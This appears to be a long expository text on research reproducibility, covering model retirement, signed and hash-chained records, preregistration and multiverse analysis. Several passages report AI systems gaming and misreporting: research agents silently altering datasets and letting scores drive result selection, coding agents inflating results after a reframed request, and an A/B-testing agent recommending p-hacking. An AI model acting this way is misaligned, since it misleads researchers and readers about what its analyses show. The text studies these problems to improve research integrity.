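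A script that a language model wrote will still run after the model is withdrawn. But if the analysis itself uses the model, for instance to score each patient's functioning from nurses' notes, anyone repeating the scoring needs the same model, and the provider decides how long it remains available.

According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), trackers report that hosted models now usually last 6–12 months, down from 18–24. Anthropic retired all its Claude 3 models between October 2025 and April 2026 with 60 to 114 days' notice, and peer review alone can take longer than some of these notice periods. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-4, o1 and several other models to shut down together on 23 October 2026.

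A lot of medical research is at risk of becoming impossible to replicate when providers retire language models. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) cites a review that found over 4,600 peer-reviewed studies of language models in clinical medicine between January 2022 and September 2025. About two-thirds of the models in those studies were ChatGPT or related OpenAI models. Even if a study reports the exact version, access date and prompts, other researchers can't rerun it once the provider has switched off the model.

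*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that its authors finished measuring a set of hosted models on 11 June 2026. When they went back on 17 August, ten of the fifteen models the study originally named were gone, so nobody could run the study as designed. The raw outputs they had kept still allow a checker to redo the statistics, but not to ask the models anything new.

If a provider withdraws the model used in a study, another team can still replicate a claim about patients with a different model or with none. If the claim is about how that model behaves, the withdrawal usually prevents both replication and reproduction. Providers also sometimes revise a model without announcing it, so a checker who gets different numbers cannot easily tell whether the original team made a mistake or the model changed. Researchers can avoid both problems by using a model whose weights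 they can download and keep, though it may not be the model they wanted to study.

Missing attempts are harder to deal with. A team with an AI research system might run a hundred analyses over a weekend and delete ninety-nine, whereas a drug company can't run a hundred trials in secret that quickly. Two-thirds of the developers in the survey disclosed how they selected results, but readers usually have to trust these disclosures. Poor logs also cause problems when everyone is honest. The original records in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* did not distinguish a failure of the model from a timeout, a fault at the provider or an error in the testing code. Five successful runs already contradicted the paper's initial conclusion about whole families of models.

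If a team ran a hundred analyses and deleted ninety-nine, a complete trace of the published run would not reveal the deleted ones. To detect them, a checker needs records the team could not edit afterwards, or a plan the team registered before it saw the data.

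## Signed and tamper-evident records of experimental data

A team that keeps its own records can change them. In the invented drug trial, someone could lower a few of the placebo group's scores in the data file after the last visit. A checker who downloaded the file later would have no earlier copy to compare it with. Instruments and outside services can make such changes detectable and tie a reading to a particular device and date.

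### Sealing one reading

Suppose that a nurse enters a patient's score on a tablet computer. Binding that score to the tablet and the time takes four steps:

1. The tablet hashes the file that holds the score. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one digit in the file gives a completely different one.
2. The tablet signs the hash with a private key, a secret number stored where the tablet's users can't read it. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key produced the signature and that the file has not changed since.
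3. An outside time-stamping authority receives the hash, adds the date and time, and signs the two together. It doesn't need the file itself.
4. The team adds the signed hash to an append-only log, whose old entries nobody can alter without detection. In the simplest kind, a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it.

*Feasibility of technical solutions for the detection of falsified images in research* (Jones, 2024) proposes the first two steps for microscopes and other imaging equipment. The checker also needs to know which public key belongs to which instrument. Web browsers solve the same problem with certificates, in which an organisation the browser already trusts confirms who owns a key. Jones suggests similar registers for instruments.

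A time-stamp shows that a file existed by a certain moment, but not when somebody made it. A team could invent a year of readings and have them stamped the next day. Dasgupta and Nuyujukian (2025), in *An open framework for archival, reproducible, and transparent science*, recommend stamping data during collection, which would at least require a forger to plan the fabrication in advance. To show that a file is no older than a certain moment, it can include an unpredictable number, such as the latest output of a public random-number service. Time-stamping authorities can fail, so *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) sealed its files with two independent kinds of attestation that fail in different ways.

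A toy hash chain shows how a checker detects a changed reading. A patient scores 62, 59, 55 and 52 at four visits. The chain gives each reading a code by multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the reading and keeping the last three digits. The code before the first reading is zero. Later, someone changes the second reading from 59 to 56.

| Visit | Original reading | Original code | Altered reading | Recomputed code |
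|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 062 | 62 | 062 |
| 2 | 59 | 493 | 56 | 490 |
| 3 | 55 | 506 | 55 | 485 |
| 4 | 52 | 594 | 52 | 447 |

If the forger leaves the old codes in place, the code 493 no longer matches the second reading. If the forger recomputes the codes, the final one becomes 447. An authority stamped the original final code, 594, on the day of the last visit, so the mismatch reveals the change.

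The toy rule is easy to beat, because raising the third reading from 55 to 76 brings the final code back to 594. Nobody knows how to find such a compensating change for SHA-256, the hash function that many real systems use.

The chain protects the readings only if at least one hash lies outside the team's reach. A team that keeps the whole chain on its own computer can rewrite it from the altered entry onwards. GitHub, where many researchers keep their code, is unsafe for the outside copy because, as Dasgupta and Nuyujukian point out, owners can delete a repository or edit its history. They prefer archives such as Zenodo, which lock a deposit once it is public. *Trustworthy Provenance for Big Data Science* (2025) argues for a blockchain, a log that many parties hold in common, because a central record may be lost or tampered with over decades. Jones considered blockchains but preferred ordinary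 certificates, since blockchains can be slow and use a lot of computing power. For most studies, a time-stamp and a copy of the latest hash at a journal would probably be enough.

Checking a long chain is slow, so large logs often use a Merkle tree instead. The log's operator hashes each record, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, covers all the records. In a log of a million records, the operator can prove that one of them belongs under a published root by supplying about 20 hashes. The other records can stay confidential, which matters when they describe patients.

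### Invented data that pass inspection

Checkers used to have a fair chance of recognising made-up data. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* (2021) describes 50 fake tumour samples that researchers made with random numbers, resampling and a method for filling in missing values. Machine learning and digit frequencies separated the fakes from real samples almost perfectly.

In 2023 the ophthalmologist Andrea Taloni and colleagues reported that the language model GPT-4 could invent a medical dataset on request. Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) tested customised versions of ChatGPT in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*. Common signs of fabrication included variables that barely correlated with each other and distributions with suspicious shapes. After refinement, such signs appeared in only 14 of 304 statistical tests, and four of the refined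 datasets passed as authentic. Others still had problems, so forensic tests remain useful, but a forger can run the published tests on a draft and revise it until it passes.

People fabricated data long before language models existed. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites an audit by editors of *Anaesthesia*, who examined patient-level data from 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020 and concluded that 44 percent contained false data. These trials were all submitted to one journal, so the figure is not an estimate for medicine as a whole. Language models have mainly reduced the skill and time a forger needs. According to *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* (2025), GPT-4o produced realistic tables of surgical patients from a written prompt, without real data to copy.

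As forgeries improve, checkers have more need of evidence created at the moment of measurement. Requiring data signed with the company's own key might have stopped Toner-Rodgers much earlier, if someone had checked whose key it was.

### What goes into the record

PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, gives software a common way to describe where data came from. Zhang, Wu and colleagues explain in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) that PROV divides a history into entities, activities and agents. In the drug trial, the data file is an entity, the visit at which the nurse took the score is an activity, and the nurse is an agent. A companion standard sets rules about the order of events, so software can catch an analysis that supposedly used a file before anyone created it. RO-Crate is a format for packaging research files with a structured description of them.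 Neither PROV nor RO-Crate requires a signature, and a forger can write a valid PROV record of an experiment that never happened.

Drug companies face stricter rules under 21 CFR Part 11, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation on electronic records, which dates from 1997. IntuitionLabs, a company that advises drug makers on software, lists the main requirements: validated systems, protection against unauthorised access, time-stamped logs of every change, and signatures permanently linked to their records. Cooley's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Use of Part 11 Electronic Systems* (2024) adds that the audit trail should link each piece of data to its originator. Inspectors also use the ALCOA principles, under which data should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate.

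These rules rely more on inspection than cryptography. According to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), the extra encryption and digital-signature measures apply to open systems, where the people responsible for the records don't control access. In a closed system, a dishonest administrator might still be able to alter the log. The FDA can send inspectors and demand the original records, but most university laboratories face no comparable check.

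Many of those laboratories use electronic notebooks, which store instrument files and results together but can lose the links between them. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (Penkov and Shen, 2026) reports an audit of a materials laboratory's notebook in which AI agents had made 26 percent of the entries over seven months. The audit traced 26 hand-typed numbers from six studies. Thirteen matched what the software extracted from the attached files, four differed, and nine had no counterpart. One coating was recorded as 319.4 metres thick. In another study, someone had entered a hardness of 14.1 gigapascals, but the stored file now gave 8.97. Nobody could tell from the database whether the file, the extraction software or the chosen measurement had changed, partly because 62 percent of files had no hash.

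None of this looks like fraud, and signing the instrument files would not have prevented it, because the links broke when people copied numbers out of the files. In two other studies, AI agents did better than people in one respect, naming the source file for every number they reported, but they did so in free text and left the notebook's table of results empty. Penkov and Shen then redesigned the notebook so that each stored number carries its source file and the version of the software that extracted it. The software can extract the numbers again to check that they still match, and in two later studies by AI agents, they all did. These results are encouraging but limited, because Penkov and Shen are testing their own notebook in a single laboratory.

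For images, the best-known system is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) compares it to a tamper-evident packet that travels with a file. The packet can record who made an image, on what device, and with what edits. The US Office of Research Integrity's *Forensic Tools for Content Provenance* presents the system as an option for researchers, but warns that some online platforms strip this information out and that a record of an edit doesn't explain why someone made it. An expert still has to judge whether a change in contrast made a protein band clearer or hid one.

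### Few instruments sign their data

Signing is still rare in laboratories. The main commercial example comes from Cytiva, which sells imaging systems for Western blots, which show proteins as dark bands. Some of these systems sign their images, and anyone can check the signatures with free software. Jones described this in 2024 as effectively a proof of concept, and Cytiva was still promoting it in a sponsored Labroots article, *Protecting Research Credibility with Image Integrity Checker* (2026). A representative of a microscope company told Jones that the company had followed community initiatives for 10 or 15 years and still had no standards to build to.

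A few robotic laboratories keep tamper-evident logs. In July 2026 an AI system called La Agente Óptima ran experiments remotely on RoboChem-Flex, a chemistry robot. Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *La Agente Óptima* that every change in the robot's state adds an entry to a hash chain. Each entry records the person or system responsible, the time, and SHA-256 hashes of the robot's state before and after. The chain makes an edit to a single entry detectable, but as in the toy example, detecting a complete rewrite requires someone outside to hold a recent hash.

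Other designs are mostly unimplemented. Zhang and colleagues propose a detailed record of robot movements, instrument readings and safety decisions, but they have not yet built the export to PROV or the adapters for a common instrument standard.

### When a faithful record is wrong

If a software error on the tablets inflated the drug group's scores, a tablet with a private key would sign the inflated scores, and every signature would be valid. Signatures would also be valid on wrong readings from a badly calibrated balance or thermometer.

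The sample can also be wrong. The software that controls RoboChem-Flex can't detect whether a vial contains the right liquid, so the robot won't begin until a named technician has certified the layout at the bench. If the technician mixes up two bottles, the log will preserve the mistake under their name. The settings can be wrong too. During the July experiments, the AI system's script didn't specify the type of scan, so its request used the instrument's default instead of the fluorine scan the researchers wanted. A human operator noticed the error, which the hash chain would not have revealed.

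Machines sometimes report finishing a step that they never physically completed. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore asks that records include evidence of completion and the instrument's calibration, in addition to the software's acknowledgement. It proposes testing these records by checking whether a reader can follow one sample through every operation and see which steps were physically verified.

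A dishonest researcher can stage the input, for example by displaying a fake image on a screen and photographing it with a camera that signs its photographs. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* also records depth information, which should help expose this trick, but it would be little use for a Western blot because a real blot is also flat.

Signing systems have flaws. In September 2025 a user named Adam Horshack showed that he could bypass the authenticity check on a Nikon Z6 III through its multiple-exposure function, as heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* recounts. Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. heise online's *Photo news* found that other verification sites still accepted the falsified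 images.

A thief who copies an instrument's private key can sign any file. The maker can revoke the certificate after discovering the theft, but this also casts doubt on genuine files signed with the same key. Independent time-stamps limit the damage, because a checker can still accept files stamped before the theft.

### Privacy, vendors and old equipment

A published hash can reveal a patient's score. A score from 0 to 100 has only 101 possible values, so anyone who knew the rest of the file could hash every version and see which one matched. The tablet can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it. If a patient later asks the team to delete her data, the team can erase the score and the random number and leave the hash in the log, where it reveals practically nothing.

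Laboratories that rely on a manufacturer's signing system also need the manufacturer to keep its certificates and checking software available. Cytiva's checker is free but proprietary, and Jones recommends open-source tools that work with any manufacturer's equipment.

Many laboratories own instruments that can't sign their data, and some researchers build their own instruments or read measurements off a dial. Jones warns that journals may exclude researchers at poorer institutions if they begin to require certified images. He suggests that a repository could certify images when researchers upload them, although this is less secure because the file could be altered before it is uploaded. The Office of Research Integrity suggests that a missing credential should prompt scepticism and further scrutiny. That might become reasonable once most instruments sign their data, but for now a missing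 signature usually means only that the instrument couldn't produce one.

### Logging every run

An append-only log can also expose runs that a team leaves out of its paper. If the system numbers and logs each run before the result appears, readers can see when a team has published only one run out of a hundred, and the team can't delete an entry without breaking the chain.

*Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) released a ledger of this kind for machine learning experiments run by an AI system. Each trial has an entry with the final decision and, if the trial failed, the type of failure, so readers can count the failures. However, the release leaves out the detailed run logs, and the evidence for its date is a copy added to a GitHub repository on 25 May 2026, which is weaker than a trusted time-stamp.

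A log does not include runs that bypassed it. A lab can set a robot to run only when its log is working, but a chemist can still try the reaction by hand on the next bench. An analyst can copy a trial's data to a laptop and fit fifty models without logging any of them. A claim that every run was logged is therefore more convincing for experiments that need scarce equipment under someone else's control than for analyses of a file that anyone can copy.

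The team can log all hundred runs and still claim that ninety-nine were practice. To dispute this, a reader needs to know which run the team chose as its test before it saw the results. Reviewers in the COMPare project could make this kind of check for 67 trials in five leading medical journals because the researchers had specified their outcomes in advance. The reviewers found that the published reports added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without disclosing them as new.

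## What preregistration establishes

Researchers preregister a study by filing a public, time-stamped plan of their hypotheses and analyses before they see the data. Readers can then tell whether the researchers planned a test in advance or could have picked it because it gave a favorable result.

For the invented drug trial, the plan would specify the outcome, the number of patients, the statistical test and whether to count patients who stop taking their tablets. This last rule matters most here, because the result was significant only without the twelve patients who stopped. If the plan was to count everyone, the published analysis departed from it. If the plan was to exclude those who stopped, critics could still call that a poor choice, but they could not say the team made it to get a p-value below 0.05.

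The team uploads the plan to a registry, which dates it and keeps a copy that the team can't alter. The team then collects the data, runs the planned analysis and reports the result whatever it is. It can also run other analyses if it labels them exploratory. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, notes that ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry of medical trials, opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries. The main registry for the social sciences, OSF Registries, has more than 100,000 public entries.

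Some registrations are only a few lines long. A pre-analysis plan, common in economics, specifies the exact variables, exclusions and statistical models, sometimes with the code. In a registered report, a journal's reviewers assess the question and methods before the results exist, and the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the team follows the plan. This removes much of the incentive to find a significant result and keeps the journal from rejecting a study for finding nothing.

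### Twenty tests of a useless drug

Suppose the drug does nothing, and the team tests 20 unrelated outcomes, such as sleep, grip strength and blood pressure. Each test has a 95 percent chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36 percent. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore:

1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ = 0.64

If a team runs independent tests of effects that don't exist, each with a 5 percent false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 23 percent with five tests and over 99 percent with a hundred. A team that runs twenty such tests and publishes only the significant outcome reports a false-positive rate of 5 percent, when the rate for its whole procedure was 64 percent.

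Different analyses of one outcome usually overlap. The analyses with and without the twelve patients share the other 200, so they will often agree. Twenty overlapping analyses therefore produce a false positive less often than twenty independent ones, but the rate can still be far above 5 percent, and no simple formula gives it.

Statisticians can correct for multiple tests if they know how many there were. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value must be below 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false positive back to just under 5 percent. A reader who sees one test in a paper doesn't know whether to divide by 1 or by 20, but a detailed registration gives the number.

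Multiple comparisons can be a problem even when a researcher runs only one test. In 2013 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described a "garden of forking paths", in which an analyst looks at the data, makes a sensible choice and runs one test, but would have chosen differently had the data been different. An honest analyst may never notice this. A plan written before anyone sees the data prevents it because the choice can't depend on the data.

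### Do registered studies come out differently?

In 2021 Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports. Part of the gap may exist because 41 of the registered reports were replications, often of findings that people already doubted. But only half of the 30 that tested something new had positive results. Researchers may also choose this format for riskier ideas, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to p-hacking, to journals rejecting null results or to the choice of hypotheses.

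Ordinary preregistration has a weaker record. Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2024) checked 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in economics for a suspicious excess of results just past the threshold of significance. Preregistration alone made no clear difference, but studies with a pre-analysis plan had less of this excess. A team that registers only "we will test whether the drug helps" can still run nearly every analysis it might have tried without registering.

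Some comparisons support Vaccaro's claim that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. But Olmo van den Akker and colleagues (2024) found neither difference when they matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did have larger samples and more often included a calculation of statistical power. The benefit of preregistration therefore seems to depend on how specific the plan is and whether anyone compares it with the paper.

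Few readers compare a paper with its preregistered plan, and authors often don't disclose where they departed from it. Aline Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked 27 studies that *Psychological Science* had published with a preregistration badge. Only two had followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every departure and nine disclosed none. Departing from a plan can be reasonable, for instance when fewer patients enrol than expected, but readers need to know about it.

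The best-known failure of preregistration involved its advocates. In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues, including Brian Nosek of the Center for Open Science, reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that new findings replicated at a high rate when laboratories used rigorous practices such as preregistration. They stated that their own analyses were preregistered. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer compared the paper with the project's records and found no registration of the central analysis. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Protzko and colleagues accepted that their statement about preregistration was wrong but disputed the editors' other concerns. Public records made it possible to correct the error, which peer review had missed.

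### What a filed plan leaves open

A time-stamp proves that a plan existed by a certain date, but not that the team hadn't already seen the data. This matters less for a new drug trial, because the registry entry should predate the first patient's enrollment, and hospitals have their own records of enrollment dates. For an analysis of old hospital records, readers mostly have to take the team's word that it hadn't seen the data.

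Teams can also file several plans and publish only the one that worked, but registries make this harder. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, note that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions and that OSF makes registrations public after an embargo. A reader who finds nine unpublished registrations beside a published one has good reason to be suspicious.

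Registering a study also does not improve its design. A team can follow its plan exactly and still be misled by the physiotherapy or the faulty tablet software.

### Searching before filing

Preregistration protects readers best when the data don't exist yet. If they already exist, an AI system can run thousands of analyses on them in the time a person needs for a few, and the user can then register the best one as if nobody had looked at the data. Such a search used to take an analyst weeks, which limited it even when nobody was checking.

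Vaccaro illustrates the scale with a simulated study of whether language models show anchoring, a tendency to drift towards a number they have just seen. She varied the model, the prompt, the question and other details to make 2,430 specifications, each a complete set of choices. The results ranged from a strong drift towards the number to a strong drift away from it. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a check on one another.

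Reviewers who read only the finished paper will often miss such a search. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), an experiment on selective analysis by AI agents, many of the resulting reports passed a review of their methods. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* tested a language model as an auditor of machine-written research. The model correctly judged whether there was a methodological fault 51 percent of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74 percent of the time when also given the logs and code.

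### Whether AI systems p-hack without being asked

The two systems in that paper let test scores influence which results they selected, though no user had asked them to. The fault comes from how developers built the selection step, so it can occur even when no one wants a particular answer. The paper found no evidence that the systems deliberately reported whichever metric made their results look best, but both sometimes made their own datasets or used only part of the ones supplied, without saying so in the write-up.

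General-purpose coding agents behaved differently in a study by Samuel Asher and colleagues (2026). They gave Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex four published political science datasets with little or no effect. Balani and Panda (2026) summarise the results in *Reporting Under Pressure*. The agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and the agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. But when the request was framed as reporting the uncertainty in the estimate, they searched systematically through specifications and produced inflated results. The inflation was greater where the research design left more choices open.

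Thomas and colleagues cite both studies for the claim that AI systems p-hack "frequently and without human direction". The first supports the part about human direction, at least for two systems. On Balani and Panda's account, the second points the other way, because the agents began searching only after a person had found the right wording. (In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), an instruction to favour the hypothesis also moved the estimates little, though it changed Claude Code's verdicts.)

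Users with a stake in the result do find such wordings. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different users. In some sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing readings from unfavourable days. Some staff asked it whether any seven-day period gave a significant result, or whether they could justify dropping a particular date. The team now audits finished sessions for such requests. The paper doesn't establish how common the requests were, but they came from ordinary employees who wanted their experiments to succeed, not from researchers testing the agent's limits.

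Even an agent with no preferred result can mislead if it doesn't count its own tests. Ding and colleagues observe that research agents now routinely compute p-values, but there is still no automation for deciding whether a test is suitable, has enough power and needs correcting for multiple testing.

*Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes replaying the agent's search afterwards and using the replays to correct the p-value. In the drug trial, one could shuffle the labels "drug" and "placebo" at random, so that any real effect disappears, and let the agent search again. If it finds a p-value of 0.035 or lower in 40 of 100 shuffled files, its original 0.035 is very little evidence that the drug works. Nobody could do this with a human analyst, who would remember the first search and tire of the rest. But the correction requires the same agent and instructions, and it can't account for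 analyses that a person tried before starting the agent.

### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

Thomas and colleagues look for a new point at which researchers can commit in advance when they use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to score patients' functioning from nurses' notes. Because the notes and the model already exist, a researcher can keep rewording the prompt until the drug group looks better. Researchers can't test prompts on a model that hasn't been released, so they could commit to a prompt before the release.

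Under Thomas and colleagues' protocol, researchers develop the whole procedure on current models. They then register it, with the exact prompts, the settings, the rule for unusable answers and a definition of eligible future models, which must be precise enough for an outsider to apply. When the first eligible model comes out, they run the registered procedure on it and report the result. In the period Thomas and colleagues studied, a researcher who registered on a random day would have waited an average of 14.5 days for an eligible model.

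The experimenters tested the protocol on two questions with known answers. For the first, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by a human or generated by AI. The reviews predate publicly available chatbots, so the correct share of AI-generated reviews is presumably zero, and the experimenters counted a result of 3 percent or more as a successful hack. For the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day should have fewer calories about half the time, and the experimenters counted a result of 53 percent or more as a successful hack.

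The experiment covered 20 models from four companies and 11 configurations, which differed in their prompts, their randomness settings and whether the model received items one at a time or in batches of ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called none of the reviews AI-generated when it received them one at a time with the plain prompt, but 13 percent when it received them in batches of ten. A researcher hoping to expose AI-written reviews could have registered the second configuration. In that configuration, the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, called none of the reviews AI-generated.

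| | Hacks on one model | Failed on the next model | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% |
| Preregistered test, both tasks | 7 | 6 | 85.7% |

Thomas and colleagues preregistered their own test on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven configurations had hacked the previous model, and only one still worked on Grok 4.20. This result is encouraging, but seven cases are compatible with a true blocking rate anywhere from about 49 to 97 percent, and all seven involve the same pair of models. The protocol also blocked at least 60 percent of hacks when a researcher chose the most promising configuration. In the diary task, it detected real effects about as often as a second measurement with the same model would.

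The 72.7 percent diary result is less impressive than it looks because the threshold was only 53 percent. A model guessing at random on each of the 100 pairs would reach that nearly a third of the time. Across the diary experiment, 44 of the 184 usable results (24 percent) reached it, so a configuration picked without regard to its past success would have missed it 76 percent of the time. Only two of those 44 hacks reached 59 percent, the level a conventional one-sided test would require by the paper's calculation. Most of the hacks therefore look like small fluctuations that didn't recur. Choosing a lucky fluctuation is still p-hacking, and the protocol does stop much of it, but the diary experiment provides little evidence about prompts that reliably bias every model.

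Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two tasks, both with two possible answers, and that some hacks survive. Later models could also be hacked, since four of the six released after the registration had at least one configuration that worked. The protocol tests whether a result depends on one model, but it can't test whether an apparent drug effect depends on the original patients, because the new model reads the same notes about them. If the drug group happened to include more slow decliners, a better model may detect the false difference more accurately, and only new patients can test for that.

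### Registering experiments on AI agents

When the language model is the experimental subject, as in Vaccaro's anchoring example, new data costs almost nothing. John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that there is little point in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make hidden searches easier, so committing to a plan in advance matters more. Horton's argument would be strong if critics regularly reran such studies with their own prompts and models, since that would be replication. Vaccaro doubts that busy reviewers will do this, and she is probably right about most papers.

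Vaccaro's template asks for exact model versions, complete prompts and settings, and a rule for handling refusals. It also asks how many prompts and models the team tried during development. A researcher who tried fifteen prompts has done nothing wrong, but readers should know that the registered prompt may have been the best of the fifteen. People can lie about this, as she concedes, but making a false statement on a dated public form is riskier than leaving the information out.

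Researchers who don't want to rely on one specification can register a set of them and promise to report every result. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) builds this commitment into its software. One agent fixes the list of alternative analyses before any agent estimates them, and the agents that prepare the data may not test the treatment's effect on any outcome. This is stronger than a promise because searching for a favorable result would require getting around the software's restrictions. Restricting access to the data can't remove what the models may have learned about some of the 324 papers in training.

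### Repairing a registered plan

A team that finds a bug in the registered procedure of an automated study must either run the study with the bug or change the plan and risk looking dishonest. In *Patching the Protocol*, Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) describe three repairs from their own research, in which a language model proposes rules and a program checks them.

In one study, the program had to find a way to pay 20 simulated workers from a budget of 50, but each worker needed at least 3, for a minimum of 60, so no proposal could pass. The team noticed and raised the budget to 100 before collecting data. Otherwise, it might have concluded that language models can't design payment schemes. In another study, the scoring program altered its own input, and every rule got the same score. Nothing crashed, so the full experiment would have produced a complete dataset that was useless.

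The third bug appeared after data collection had begun. With 37 pairs of test cases already saved, the program crashed because it couldn't handle a case with no feasible schedule. The team fixed the bug and kept the 37 pairs. To justify keeping them, it published a check anyone can rerun to confirm that none of them contained such a case.

Chen and colleagues recommend a changelog that nobody can edit, in which each entry states the fault, the repair and the effect on data already collected. They also say that the criteria for judging the result must not change after data collection starts. These rules are sensible, but they come from three cases that the team audited itself. Chen and colleagues admit that the rules also leave the choice of new values open. A budget of 70 would have made the payment study possible too, and in a simulation that takes little compute, a less honest team could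 try both budgets before writing its changelog entry.

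## Testing a finding against other defensible analyses

A registered plan commits a team to one analysis, but another reasonable plan might have given a different answer. In the invented drug trial, for example, the benefit is no longer significant if the team counts the twelve patients who stopped taking their tablets. Somebody has to run the other analyses to find out how much a result depends on such choices.

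One of the two main ways to test a finding against other defensible analyses is a many-analysts study, in which organisers give separate teams the same data and question, and each team chooses its own methods. Their methods often differ because, as *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* explains, the theory behind a study rarely provides much guidance on how to analyse its data.

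In a multiverse analysis, which Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016, a single team lists the analytic choices and runs every possible combination of the defensible options. Specification-curve analysis, a similar method that Uri Simonsohn and colleagues published in 2020, plots all the estimates from smallest to largest and marks below each one the options that produced it.

### A grid of 24 analyses

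Suppose a statistician varies three choices in the drug trial:

- For the twelve patients who stopped, she can leave them out, use their scores from the final visit, or use their last scores before they stopped.
- She can adjust for how ill each person was at the start, or not.
- She can measure decline in four ways: from the first score to the final one, from the first score to the average of the last two visits, by fitting a line through every visit, or from first to final with the most extreme declines capped.

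This makes 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 specifications. Every one favours the drug, with these p-values:

| Patients who stopped | Adjusted? | Final score | Last two visits | Fitted line | Extremes capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | No | 0.035 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Left out | Yes | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Final-visit scores | No | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Final-visit scores | Yes | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
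| Scores before stopping | No | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Scores before stopping | Yes | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Eleven of the 24 results (46 percent) are significant. Seven of the eight analyses that leave out the twelve patients are significant, but none of the eight that use their final-visit scores are. Adjusting for initial illness makes little difference, since six of the twelve adjusted analyses are significant, compared with five of the twelve unadjusted ones. Debate about this trial should therefore focus on how to handle the twelve patients.

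The analyses use nearly all the same patients, so the eleven significant results don't count as eleven separate confirmations. Shuffling the "drug" and "placebo" labels, as in the proposed check on AI agents' searches, can also test the grid as a whole. If the median estimate from shuffled data is often as large as the real one, the grid offers little evidence of a benefit.

Real studies involve many more choices. The median paper examined in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* had 26. With only two options for each, a full grid would contain about 67 million specifications. A multiverse analysis therefore also depends on its designer's judgement about which choices to vary.

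### How far human analysts disagree

In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues reported on 29 teams that examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a significant bias and nine did not. The odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, according to *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026). At the low end, dark-skinned players had slightly lower odds of a red card than light-skinned ones, and at the high end they had almost three times the odds.

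Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave many teams one set of brain scans and also got conflicting conclusions. The teams' main results were yes-or-no verdicts on each hypothesis, which don't show how far apart the underlying estimates were. This problem is common in many-analysts studies. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, a review covering the social sciences, found only three such studies that reported effect sizes in comparable units with standard errors.

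Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to test one hypothesis about immigration and social policy, and the teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect. The organisers recorded the teams' choices, but as Balaji and colleagues point out, 95.2 percent of the variation in results remained unexplained.

Albert Menkveld and colleagues (2024) called this kind of variation "nonstandard error". It is how much an estimate varies when different researchers analyse the same sample, whereas standard error is how much it would vary if they drew new samples. Among 164 teams testing six hypotheses about financial markets, the two kinds of error were of similar size. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) puts the work involved at about 27 person-years.

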